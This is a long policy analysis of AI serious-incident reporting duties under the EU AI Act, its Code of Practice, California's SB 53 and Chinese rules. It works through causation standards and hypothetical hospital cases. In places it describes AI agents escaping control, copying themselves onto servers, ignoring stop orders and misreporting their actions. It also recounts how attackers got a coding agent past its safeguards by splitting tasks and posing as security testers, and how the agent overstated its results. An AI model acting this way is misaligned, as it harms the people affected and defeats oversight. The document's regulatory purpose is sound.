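If a company has to report early and on little evidence, many of its reports will be wrong. Suppose staff read the worst 500 of the 10,000 conversations the monitor flags in a day and find 50 suspicious, one of which turns out to be a serious incident. A duty to report every suspicion would produce 49 useless reports and one useful one. Waiting for reasonable certainty would remove most of the 49 but delay the useful report, perhaps by several days.

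The useless reports could delay the useful one too, if an official has to read through them to find it. For a regulator with a handful of staff, fifty reports a day might be worse than five good ones a week. Companies may also report defensively. A late report can lead to a fine and an unnecessary one usually can't, so lawyers will tend to recommend reporting when in doubt.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) favours adverse event reporting because even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every harm. It advises governments to set reporting thresholds to suit their goals and to change them as the technology develops. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says California must ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. It lists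 the sorting of incident information among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

That choice may soon become more urgent. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that include expanding safety incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). If California adds less serious events to the list, a low standard of certainty will produce many more reports than it does now, when most reportable events are disasters, injuries or deaths.

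One way to limit the number of reports is to accept periodic summaries of common, minor events. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to accept quarterly summaries of malfunctions in many lower-risk devices, although in 2016 the FDA was still requiring individual reports. Summaries would suit minor AI failures, where the pattern matters more than any single case, but would be far too slow for an uncontrolled AI agent in a hospital's network.

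The consumer-product rules also limit what a firm must report at first. It can make its initial report by telephone if it confirms it in writing within 48 hours, and it only has to give the information reasonably available. It must then file a full report unless the Commission's staff see no substantial hazard and tell it that it has done enough. An AI developer could likewise send a few lines when it suspects an incident, and the authority could decide which cases need a fuller report. The authority would need enough staff to reply quickly, because a developer that heard nothing would have to prepare a full report on every false alarm.

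## How closely must the harm be linked to the model?

A company can be certain that a patient died without knowing whether its model played any part in the death. It then needs to know how many steps, and whose decisions, can come between the model's output and the harm before the link is too indirect to count. It also needs to know how strong the evidence of that link must be before a report is due.

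The link between a model and a harm can be indirect or uncertain. If a doctor follows a model's bad advice and injures a patient, everyone may agree on the facts but still disagree about whether the model or the doctor caused the injury. If a pump fails and a model is one of three possible causes, the link would be direct if the model sent the wrong command, but nobody knows yet whether it did. Neither issue arises under the Chinese operator rules, because they cover harm to a network whatever caused it.

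### The causal words in EU law and SB 53

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms, according to the text artificialintelligenceact.eu prints beside Article 73. That definition covers only finished systems. For models, under Recital 115, a provider should report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Recitals explain an EU law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but they create no duties of their own.

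Together, the two texts describe two causal steps. The model causes an incident in some system, and that incident leads to harm. "Directly or indirectly" qualifies only the second step. A provider could therefore argue that its model did not "cause" an incident if the model's slightly odd answer set off a bug in a customer's software. This argument is fairly weak, because the Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models apply the phrase "directly or indirectly" to a malfunction of the model itself. The recital also mentions development, so the incident can happen before the model's release.

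The enacted text of California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) uses several causal phrases for incidents and harm, but none contains the word "indirectly". Theft or alteration of a model's weights counts if it "results in" death or bodily injury, and a loss of control counts if it is "causing" either. For stolen weights, "results in" must include indirect harm, although a developer might argue that only direct causes qualify. Stolen weights harm people only after someone decides to run the model and do something harmful with it. If "results in" excluded harm that passes through another person's decision, the clause would cover almost nothing.

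The stricter phrase, "materially contribute", is in the definition of catastrophic risk. That definition also excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". The exclusion limits two of the four kinds of critical safety incident: a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and deception that materially increases catastrophic risk. It doesn't appear in the clauses on the other two, stolen weights and loss of control.

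Suppose an agent escapes its developer's control and copies itself onto a water company's servers. That night, an old fault in the pump software floods a town and kills 60 people. If the agent did not interfere with the pumps, it did not materially contribute to the flood, so the flood is not a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The answer would be much less clear if the agent's copies had overloaded the server that would have raised the alarm.

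### But-for causes and material contributions

The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 uses a but-for test, as lawyers often do to establish causation. A malfunction or other incident counts as a cause if the harm would not have happened "in its concrete form" without it. Under this wording, an incident can be a cause even if a similar harm would have happened later anyway. For example, if a patient with a fatal illness dies in March because of a wrong dose, the dose caused the death even if the illness would have killed the patient in June.

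The but-for test can be too broad. If an AI assistant schedules a site visit for the wrong day and the roof falls in that day, seriously injuring the visitor, the mistake is a but-for cause of the injury, because the visitor would otherwise have been unhurt. But the mistake did not weaken the roof, and the AI Office would learn nothing from a report about it.

The but-for test can also include too little. Suppose two agents from different companies each send a command that is enough by itself to shut down a hospital's ventilation. The shutdown would still have happened if either command were removed, so neither agent is a but-for cause, and on a literal reading neither provider has to report. A test of material contribution handles both examples better because it depends on how much a factor added to the harm. It would exclude the calendar mistake, which added nothing to the danger, and include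 both agents' commands, since each was enough to cause all the harm.

SB 53 doesn't define a material contribution. California's courts use a similar test, the "substantial factor", in injury cases. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), which concerned asbestos from several manufacturers, the California Supreme Court required only that a cause's contribution be more than negligible or theoretical. If a court borrowed that standard, "materially contribute" would exclude little beyond cases where the model was merely present, like the agent on the water company's server. A developer would argue that "materially" implies a larger contribution, and the statute's wording permits that reading.

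A but-for test is hardest to apply when harm comes from several AI systems interacting. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft guidance for assuming that a single system causes each incident. One of its examples is Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other and prices rose without explicit coordination. Prices might still have risen if any one station had not used its algorithm. The paper recommends that the guidance expressly recognise that unexpected behaviour can come from interaction between systems.

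### When a person decides in between

Most AI systems in medicine, banking and recruitment advise someone who then acts. If that person's decision broke the causal chain, Article 73 would rarely apply to them. The Commission's draft gives four examples of indirect causation, and in each of them someone acts on the system's output:

- a system analyses a medical image wrongly, and a physician relies on it for a diagnosis or treatment that harms the patient
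- a credit-scoring system wrongly flags a person as unreliable, and the lender refuses a loan
- a system classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify
- a recruitment system discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only those who remain

Latham & Watkins draws the same conclusion from the draft, that an indirect link is enough.

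The first two examples would probably not be reportable under Article 73. Software that analyses scans for diagnosis is normally a medical device, and for medical devices Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, since device law already covers injuries. A single refused loan isn't enough either, because the draft limits reportable breaches of fundamental rights to significant ones on a large scale. A system that refused everyone from certain neighbourhoods would qualify. The examples are still good evidence of how the Commission understands "indirectly".

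Under the draft, the user must have used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and the incident must not be due to "unexpected errors by the system-users". If a program correctly marks a tumour and the doctor overlooks the mark, the program hasn't malfunctioned and the error is the doctor's. If the program misses the tumour and the doctor reasonably relies on its result, the link between the program and the harm is indirect but sufficient.

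The case is difficult when a program misses a tumour any radiologist would have seen and a tired doctor signs the result without looking. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to watch for "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The provider would therefore have trouble calling the doctor's mistake unexpected, so the harm probably counts.

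Under SB 53, neither the wrong scan nor the refused loan would be reportable, even if the scan program had harmed hundreds of patients. This is mainly because of the kinds of incident the law covers, not its causal wording. A mistaken diagnosis involves no stolen weights and, in any ordinary sense, no loss of control. Giving a doctor bad advice also falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers only three kinds of conduct: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; certain cyberattacks and crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; and evading control.

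Comparing the causal words requires a different event. Suppose an agent that has escaped its developer's control changes a dose in a hospital's drug records, and a patient is injured when a nurse gives that dose. In California injury law, a later human act usually breaks the chain of causation only if it was highly unusual, and it is normal for a nurse to follow a drug record. The loss of control would therefore probably count as "causing" the injury, just as the malfunction would count under the EU's wording.

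SB 53's definition covers some harm that people cause deliberately, such as deaths from a biological weapon they built and released with a model's expert-level help. It covers cyberattacks and crimes like theft only if the model acted with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, so an attack in which a hacker approved each step would fall outside that category.

### From "reasonably possible" to "reasonable likelihood"

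The EU's standard of proof resembles an older one in medical-device law. Article 87 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires a manufacturer to report a serious incident immediately after it establishes a causal relationship between the incident and its device "or that such causal relationship is reasonably possible". The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) has nearly the same structure but requires a causal link "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link".

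Both articles also lower the threshold to suspicion after a death, set outer limits of 15, 10 and 2 days, and allow an incomplete first report. The AI Act's drafters evidently worked from the device rules. The European Commission's officials seem to have done so too, since their draft reporting form has a field for the "manufacturer awareness date" although the Act regulates "providers".

National device regulators explain "reasonably possible" in the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023). A link is reasonably possible if the manufacturer cannot reasonably exclude the device as a contributory cause. The manufacturer should weigh:

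- whether the link is clinically or medically plausible
- what healthcare professionals think
- its own preliminary assessment
- its technical documentation and any similar earlier incidents
- any other relevant evidence it holds

Where several devices and drugs are involved, the manufacturer should assume that its device may have contributed. This answers part of the criticism about interacting AI systems, because each provider would have to report a possible contribution without first identifying a single cause. The guidance isn't binding. According to *MDCG 2023-3 Q&A on vigilance terms and concepts* (Kemp, 2025), a revision in January 2025 made only editorial changes, so the regulators' reading probably hasn't changed.

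The AI Act's phrase may not have the same meaning, for two reasons. First, in ordinary English something can be possible without being likely, and the device regulators seem to have had to choose between the two standards. An undated working draft of their guidance, Pharma Deutschland's *Criterion C*, contains both "likely to exist" and "cannot be excluded as a contributory cause", and the published text keeps only a version of the second phrase. Second, the AI Act has no counterpart to Article 87(7), which requires a manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable to report it anyway.

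The Commission's draft guidance makes the required link even less clear. After its but-for test, it adds in brackets that the harm would be "reasonably likely respectively more probable not to have occurred" without the malfunction. This could mean either that a reasonable likelihood is sufficient, as in the Act, or that the provider needs a probability above 50%. On the second reading, an AI provider could wait for much better evidence before reporting than a pacemaker manufacturer could. That would be strange, because the draft takes its list of serious health harms from a later edition of the device regulators' guidance.

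The Code of Practice uses the phrase "suspect with reasonable likelihood", in which "suspect" implies a low threshold and "reasonable likelihood" a higher one. Two summaries use wording closer to the low threshold. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes a model that causes or "is reasonably suspected to have caused" the harm, and act legal refers to a "reasonable suspicion". Neither summary is authoritative, but they suggest that the Code's readers would be surprised if a provider waited for a probability above 50%.

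SB 53 sets no standard of proof for the causal link. If the Attorney General sued over a missing report, the usual civil standard would presumably apply, so the state would have to show that the loss of control more likely than not caused the injury. An EU authority would only have to show that a link was reasonably likely when the provider should have reported, even if the link later turned out not to exist.

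### Twelve failures instead of eight

A hypothetical example illustrates the gap between these standards. A hospital group starts using a program built on a model to decide which patients need urgent follow-up. Staff miss 8 urgent cases in an ordinary quarter and 12 in the first quarter with the program, although the number and mix of patients are the same.

The best estimate is that 8 of the 12 cases would have been missed anyway and that the model caused the other 4. Without further evidence about an individual patient, the chance that the model caused that patient's case to be missed is 4 in 12, or 33%.

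| Standard | Where it comes from | Does 33% meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot reasonably be excluded as a contributory cause | Device regulators' guidance | Yes |
| Suspicion of a causal relationship | AI Act, Article 73(4), for deaths | Almost certainly |
| Reasonable likelihood of a link | AI Act, Article 73(2) | Arguably |
| More likely than not | Civil lawsuits in California, and one reading of the Commission's draft | No |

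Statistics alone would meet the last test only if the number of missed cases exceeded 16, twice the usual number, because the extra cases would then outnumber the ordinary ones. A US federal appeals court applied this arithmetic in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a case under California law about a morning sickness drug, and required the plaintiffs to show that the drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

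That rule works badly for reporting, though it may be sensible for deciding who pays damages. A provider that examined the 12 patients one at a time would find a 33% chance that the model had harmed each one and report none of the cases, even though its best estimate would be that the model had harmed four people.

The estimate of four is uncertain. If the true average is 8 and cases occur independently, a quarter with 12 or more happens by luck about one time in nine. If 120 cases were missed when 80 were expected, the chance that the model caused any particular one would still be 33%, but luck would be a very poor explanation for the increase. The calculation can also understate the harm. If the program prevented 5 of the usual 8 failures and caused 9 new ones, the total would still be 12, but the model would have caused 75% of them.

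Evidence about individual patients can change the answer within a few hours. Suppose the logs show that in 5 of the 12 cases the program correctly marked the patient as urgent and staff overlooked the mark. If the model still accounts for 4 failures, they must be among the other 7 cases. The chance that the model accounts for the failure in each of those cases then rises to 57%, which exceeds even the strictest standard in the table.

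### Logs, versions and re-runs

A record of the model's inputs and outputs is usually the best evidence. It shows whether the output was wrong, which immediately rules out many suspected incidents. For an agent, the record must also include its tool calls, meaning the commands it sent to other software, and the replies. An agent may report in its summary that it closed a valve when its tool call opened it.

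A record of the exact model version matters because developers update models often, and last month's error may not exist in today's version. A record of the surrounding software matters too, because a customer's program may have cut off half of the patient's history before sending it to the model. The model's answer may have been reasonable given the incomplete history it received.

Engineers can then send the stored request to the model again, but the result may differ. Most models generate text partly at random. Even with that randomness switched off, small differences in how the servers group requests and perform calculations can change an answer. The original output may also have depended on a web page that has since changed, another agent's message, or a safety filter the developer has replaced.

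One clean re-run therefore proves little. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain request 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that 20 re-runs will all look fine. It takes about 60 re-runs to bring that chance below 5%. Even a re-run that reproduces the error does not show that the error caused the harm, because the doctor may never have read the answer.

Re-runs are more useful for finding out which part of the system caused the error. Engineers can remove the customer's instructions, restore the missing patient history or switch to the previous model, and see whether the error disappears. They can perform this but-for test as long as someone has kept the inputs.

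act legal, explaining the Commission's approach, notes that the relevant information is often scattered and easily overwritten by the time a provider hears of an incident. Signatories to the Code are therefore expected to track this information in advance and keep their documentation for at least five years. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that they must watch outside sources such as media reports, research papers and incident databases. These sources may hold the only evidence of harm that happened after the model's answer left the developer's servers.

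Repairing the system can also destroy evidence. Under Article 73(6), a provider must inform the authorities before altering a high-risk system in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's draft gives software updates, changed log files, overwritten training data and disabled monitoring tools as examples. A provider that finds a dangerous fault will want to fix it the same day, and the simplest way to do so lawfully is to tell the authority first. The need for a quick repair may therefore bring the report forward more than any dispute about the likelihood of a causal link.

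### How loose should the link be?

The main reason to accept a weak link is that it helps authorities spot harmful patterns early, which the Commission's draft lists first among the purposes of Article 73. Authorities can often spot these patterns before any company can. Suppose four providers each see 12 failures where they expected 8. Each could reasonably attribute that to chance. An authority that receives all four reports sees 48 failures against an expected 32, which chance alone would produce less than one time in a hundred. If each provider waited to report until it could prove a link from its own data, the authority would have no reports to combine.

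Requiring a strict link between the model and the harm protects companies from blame for harm they didn't cause. A report that connects a model with a child's death may damage its developer even if the investigation later finds that the model wasn't responsible. According to act legal, the Commission's position is that reporting a serious incident is no admission of wrongdoing, but it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. That position should reassure providers about the regulator, but it would not obviously stop an injured patient's lawyer from using the facts in the report.

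The more serious objection to a loose link is that it could produce too many reports. The analogy with medical devices is weaker here, because a pacemaker can contribute to only certain kinds of death, whereas people ask a general-purpose model about almost everything. Around 4.8 million people die in the EU each year. If someone had asked a model about the care of 1% of them, and nobody could exclude a bad answer as a contributory cause, the device regulators' test would require about 48,000 reports a year, or more than 130 a day. Even for devices, the EU is looking to reduce the reporting burden. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) describes a plan to give manufacturers 30 days instead of 15 to report less critical incidents.

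Besides tightening the causal test, lawmakers can limit the number of reports by setting a threshold for how serious the harm must be. Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the Commission's draft sets a high threshold for breaches of fundamental rights to prevent too many reports. That threshold depends on how serious the breach is and how many people it affects, which an authority can usually check more easily than a probability. But such a threshold doesn't reduce the number of reports about deaths, since every death is serious.

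For deaths and injuries, a sensible reading of "reasonable likelihood" would require some specific evidence that the model contributed to the harm, though the evidence need not show a probability above 50%. A wrong answer in the logs or an unexplained rise in failures after an update would be enough, but the mere fact that a doctor had consulted the model would not. This test is stricter than the device regulators', as is appropriate for a product with so many uses, and the authority would still learn of the hospital group's 12 missed cases.

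According to act legal, the Code lets a signatory group similar incidents if it meets the deadline for the earliest one. The provider could therefore cover those 12 cases in one report, without first working out which four patients its model had harmed.

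## What if the harm arises through a deployer or an API customer?

When a model causes harm inside another organisation, often no single company has enough information to recognise a reportable incident. The deployer sees the harm, such as a patient receiving the wrong drug, but may not know which model its software runs on, which version was in use that day, or what instructions the software sent. The developer can see the prompts and the model's outputs, if it keeps them, but not what happened next, so a request to merge two patient files looks the same in its logs whether or not someone gets hurt.

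An API customer knows which model it chose and what instructions it wrote, but it hears about the harm only if the deployer complains. A fourth company may also be involved, because many businesses use models through a cloud platform. Amazon Web Services has told customers of Bedrock, its service for hosted models, that the models' developers can't see the customers' prompts. A developer whose model runs on Bedrock may have neither the prompts nor a contract with the API customer.

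In practice, then, the developer's deadline often starts when someone else decides to write to it.

### A hospital's agent, from the first complaint to the last report

Suppose a software firm builds an agent on a developer's model through the API and sells the agent under its own name to a hospital in the EU. The agent ranks emergency patients by urgency and updates their records. The year is 2028, when the EU's high-risk duties should apply, and the developer has signed the Code of Practice.

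- 6 March, 02:00: the agent merges the records of patients with similar names and overwrites the backups.
- 6 March, 09:00: a nurse complains to the IT desk that a patient's allergies have changed overnight.
- 6 March, 12:00: IT staff confirm that many records are wrong. The hospital switches to paper and sends ambulances elsewhere.
- 7 March, 10:00: the hospital establishes that the agent did the damage and that nobody can restore several thousand records.
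- 8 March, 09:00: the hospital tells the software firm.
- 10 March: the firm, having ruled out its own code, tells the developer.
- 13 March: the developer finds the agent's commands in its logs.

The AI Act lists sorting emergency patients as a high-risk use. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 treats the loss of patient data that can't be reliably restored as a sign of irreversible disruption, so the two-day deadlines for critical infrastructure should apply.

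| Report | Counted from | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's early warning under the NIS2 Directive | 6 March, 12:00 | 7 March, 12:00 |
| Hospital's data-breach notification under the GDPR | 6 March, 12:00 | 9 March, 12:00 |
| Hospital's notice to the software firm | 7 March, 10:00 | 8 March, 10:00 |
| Software firm's Article 73 report, if the hospital's awareness counts | 7 March | 9 March |
| Software firm's Article 73 report, if only its own awareness counts | 8 March | 10 March |
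| Developer's report under the Code, aware from the firm's message | 10 March | 12 March |
| Developer's report under the Code, aware from its logs | 13 March | 15 March |

The hospital's first two reports don't depend on the cause, so it can send them before anyone suspects the agent. The developer's report has a two-day limit, yet it could arrive nine days after the harm even if no one misses a deadline.

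The example assumes the agent isn't a medical device, since Article 73 mostly leaves those to device law. The developer's dates would be the same either way, because the Code has no exception for medical devices.

### What the hospital must tell the software firm

Under Article 26(5) of the AI Act, a deployer that has "identified" a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. Under the Commission's draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours. The provider here is the software firm, and Article 26(5) doesn't require the hospital to also tell the model's developer.

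"Identified" probably requires more than Article 73's "becomes aware". At noon on 6 March the hospital knew about the disruption and may have suspected the agent, but it hadn't yet identified the agent as the source. If that suspicion counted as awareness, and the hospital's awareness counted against the firm, the firm's two days would end on 8 March, although it first heard of the incident that morning.

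The hospital also has a duty that can start sooner. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health or safety, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and stop using the system. The nurse's complaint might be enough to trigger this duty if the staff connected it with the agent. A deployer that takes the duty seriously will often warn its supplier before it has identified any serious incident.

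If the deployer can't reach the provider, the provider's obligations pass to the deployer. Under the draft, a provider counts as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer, which leaves very little time under a two-day limit. If the hospital had taken its full 24 hours to contact the firm, and the firm had not replied for another 24, the hospital would have taken over the reporting duty at 10:00 on 9 March. The report would have been due that same day, counting from when the hospital itself became aware. A hospital in this position should write its report while it waits for the reply.

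None of this binds deployers yet, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the section containing Article 26, until 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The reporting duty for developers of general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, so for more than two years developers must report serious incidents in the EU while the AI Act does not require deployers, the organisations most likely to notice them, to tell anyone.

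### Two reports about one event

The software firm reports the hospital's lost records to the market surveillance authority because its system malfunctioned, and the developer reports them to the AI Office because its model was involved. Neither report replaces the other. The draft guidance describes the developer's duty under Article 55 separately from the firm's duty under Article 73, and the Code says that its reporting channels do not affect Article 73 obligations.

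The two reports may also conflict. On 10 March the firm might write that the model ignored its instructions, while on 15 March the developer might write that the agent was told to remove duplicates but not how to recognise one. The two companies could try to agree on an account before reporting, but they may soon be arguing over who pays for the damage, and a regulator might learn more from two independent accounts.

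The Commission may hear about the hospital incident before the developer does. A national authority that receives an Article 73 report must immediately notify the Commission, which includes the AI Office. If the firm had reported on 9 March, the AI Office could have asked the developer about the incident that day, before the firm's own message arrived. A question that named the model and described the damage would probably have made the developer aware that its model was involved, and the developer's report would have been due on 11 March. The draft does not require the AI Office to ask, but asking would be an easy way to inform a developer that no customer has contacted.

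One company might also have built both the model and the agent. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus gives the AI Office exclusive supervision of systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group, and the AI Office receives serious incident reports about them. The developer would then send both reports to one authority but would still have to work out two deadlines, because they start at different moments under Article 73 and the Code.

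### How the developer is supposed to find out

The Code requires signatories to look for incidents instead of just waiting to be notified. Under Measure 9.1, as Samwald and colleagues drafted it, signatories must review outside sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell downstream firms, users and others about direct channels for reporting incidents to the signatory or to the authorities.

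The duty to mention reporting channels applies only "if available". A signatory could read this as permission to have no channel of its own, but it would then struggle to explain how it was making reports easier. For an API customer, a useful channel would be an inbox that someone checks every day, with a form that asks for the request's time and ID and the model version. Those details would let the developer find the relevant log in minutes.

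Searching the news is less likely to help. Local newspapers might have reported on 7 March that the hospital was turning ambulances away because of "a computer problem", but hospitals have many computer problems, and few involve a language model. Even an article that blamed "an AI agent" would rarely name the company whose model the agent used. If the developer checked its customer list, it would find the software firm but not the hospital.

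The Code allows for some of this ignorance. Signatories report information "to the best of their knowledge", and they must document how their model is integrated into other systems only to the extent that they know about it. A developer with thousands of API customers is not required to investigate every product those customers sell. But it could ask customers in sensitive fields such as medicine or energy which organisations use their products, and then search the news for those names.

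### The same hospital in California and China

If the hospital were in Fresno, neither it nor the software firm would have to report anything under SB 53, which places the duty only on frontier developers. The nurse could report as a member of the public. However, the statute, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, requires Cal OES to review reports from developers but only permits it to review reports from the public. Cal OES may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the developer is not on that list. The nurse's report could therefore stay with Cal OES for months without starting the developer's 15-day reporting period.

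Lost records alone wouldn't be a critical safety incident. Suppose instead that the agent kept working after the staff ordered it to stop, and that a wrong allergy record then led to a patient's injury. This might be a loss of control that causes bodily injury. The firm's message of 10 March mentions the injury but not the order to stop, which the developer finds in its logs on 13 March. If discovery means learning the facts that make an incident reportable, the report would be due on 28 March, because the developer didn't know both facts until 13 March. If the firm hadn't mentioned the injury, the developer would have found that the agent disobeyed an order but wouldn't have found a critical safety incident, so no deadline would have started.

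In China, the hospital would have to report as a network operator if the damage reached one of the thresholds, such as a direct loss of over RMB 5 million. It would have until 16:00, counting from noon on 6 March, or until 13:00 if it qualified as critical information infrastructure. The software firm, as a supplier, would have to notify the hospital of anything it detected. The developer might never hear about the incident, and the hospital's report wouldn't need to mention an AI model.

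Different rules apply if the product is a public chatbot. As of July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). In China, Article 14 of the Interim Measures requires the "provider" of the service to report unlawful content and unlawful use. Article 22 defines a provider as an organisation or individual that uses generative AI technology to provide generative AI services, including through a programmable interface.

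A software firm that offers patients a chatbot through a hospital's website is therefore a provider, even if another company trained the model. The developer appears to be a provider too, because the Interim Measures mention interfaces. The developer could argue that it is not covered because it sells only to businesses and the Measures apply only to services to the public in mainland China. That argument has some force for an internal hospital tool, but if it also succeeded for a public chatbot, the mention of interfaces would have little effect.

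If both companies are providers, each has to act on what it discovers itself. The software firm might learn of an unlawful answer from a patient's complaint, while the developer's filter might catch the same answer as the model generates it. Article 9 requires providers and their registered users to sign service agreements that set out each side's rights and duties. A developer could use that agreement to require its API customers to pass on complaints.

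### The espionage campaign that Anthropic detected

In both real cases below, the person who did the harm used the developer's own product, with no customer in between. The developer could read the conversations but had to find out what happened in the outside world.

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic described attacks by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people approving a few important steps.

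Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with authorities. It publicly described the operation on 13 November, about two months after detecting the activity.

Anthropic could see a good deal of the activity, because an agent's commands and many of their results pass through the model. But the attackers had split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless, and had told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic could recognise the campaign only by looking at many requests together. Fernández Ashman and colleagues cite the campaign in arguing that reporting rules should cover harm that builds up over several occurrences.

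The logs were also unreliable as evidence of harm. According to Anthropic, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. An agent's report that it has entered a bank's network is weak evidence that it did, so someone has to check the raw results of its commands or ask the bank.

Under the Code, a serious cybersecurity breach must be reported within five days of the provider becoming aware of the model's involvement. If "mid-September" means 15 September, and Anthropic already knew then that Claude was attacking real networks, the report was due on 20 September. But the activity might equally have looked like a legitimate security test until well into the ten-day investigation. If Anthropic became aware only at the end of those ten days, the report was due on 30 September. The earlier deadline seems too strict if Anthropic had seen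 only the first odd requests, and the later one seems too generous, since it was banning accounts and notifying victims before the ten days were over. The five days should probably run from the day Anthropic first had good evidence of a break-in, but it hasn't published that date.

It is uncertain whether the Code's limit bound Anthropic. This depends partly on which Claude model the attackers used, because models released before August 2025 still have a transition period. The Code lists "cyberattacks" among serious cybersecurity breaches but does not specify whether it means attacks on the developer or attacks that use the developer's model. The words "involvement of their model (directly or indirectly) led to" seem broad enough to cover both.

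SB 53 would not have required a report even if it had been in force. The espionage killed nobody, and people directed the campaign and approved its main steps.

Anthropic's warnings may have started deadlines for other companies. An organisation in the EU that learned from Anthropic that intruders had copied its customers' data would have had 72 hours to notify its data protection authority, perhaps starting after a short investigation. This is the reverse of the hospital example, in which the victim's message starts the developer's deadline.

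### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. The Standard's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting* reports that OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT account linked to her in June 2025. Medicine Hat News (2026) reported that OpenAI went to the police after the shooting and said she had got around the ban with a second account.

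The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knew much more. Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) reports that an April lawsuit claims the company had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". An injured girl's family had already filed a claim in British Columbia's Supreme Court on 9 March. According to Western Standard's *Law firm provides update on Tumbler Ridge family pursuing civil claims*, the family alleges that an automated system flagged the posts, that about 12 employees reviewed them and thought the Canadian police should know, and that OpenAI's leadership rejected the request. The family also claims that ChatGPT gave the shooter information about weapons and methods.

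British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. The province had earlier said it was acting over OpenAI's "failure to notify law enforcement of threats made on its platform" (Government of British Columbia (2026)). Its claims include negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and liability for a defective product, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. The province wants OpenAI to pay for a new school and argues that one call to police could have prevented the deaths.

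According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the complaint alleges that the reviewers found a credible risk and recommended a referral, but that OpenAI's leaders decided the case didn't meet their "higher threshold" of a "credible and imminent" threat. OpenAI allegedly held the user's name, email address and approximate location for both accounts, and its privacy policy allowed it to share personal data with authorities to protect the public. Altman later apologised for not alerting the police. The province's suit followed 37 others in the United States, including 30 that survivors and witnesses filed on 2 September, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

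No court has yet ruled on these allegations. The conversations would show what ChatGPT contributed, but OpenAI has refused to show them to the province, according to Narcity.

Even if every allegation about June 2025 is true, the EU and Californian deadlines wouldn't have started that month. Under the Code, a serious incident requires a harm that has happened. The Code defines a "near miss" as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but ultimately didn't, so a threat that is still open doesn't yet qualify. A signatory may have to reassess its safety framework after a near miss, but Measure 9.3 sets no deadline for reporting one.

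After the shooting, the Code's ten-day limit for reporting a death would have started on the day OpenAI became aware that its model was involved. If the company had matched the shooter's name to the accounts on 11 February, and the conversations suggested that ChatGPT had contributed to the attack, the report would have been due on 21 February. OpenAI could have objected that the deaths happened in Canada. Measure 9.3 doesn't mention location, but the Code's stated objective is to protect against harmful effects of AI "in the Union".

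SB 53 wouldn't have required a report at any point. Eight deaths are far below its threshold for a catastrophe, nobody stole or lost control of a model, and the 24-hour rule on imminent danger applies only to critical safety incidents.

A rule like Article 14 of China's Interim Measures comes closest to triggering a reporting duty in June 2025, because it covers unlawful use of a service even if no one has been hurt. Planning a shooting would presumably count as unlawful use and writing violent fiction would not, so OpenAI's reviewers would have had to decide which the user was doing. The article would apply to ChatGPT only if OpenAI offered it to the public in mainland China.

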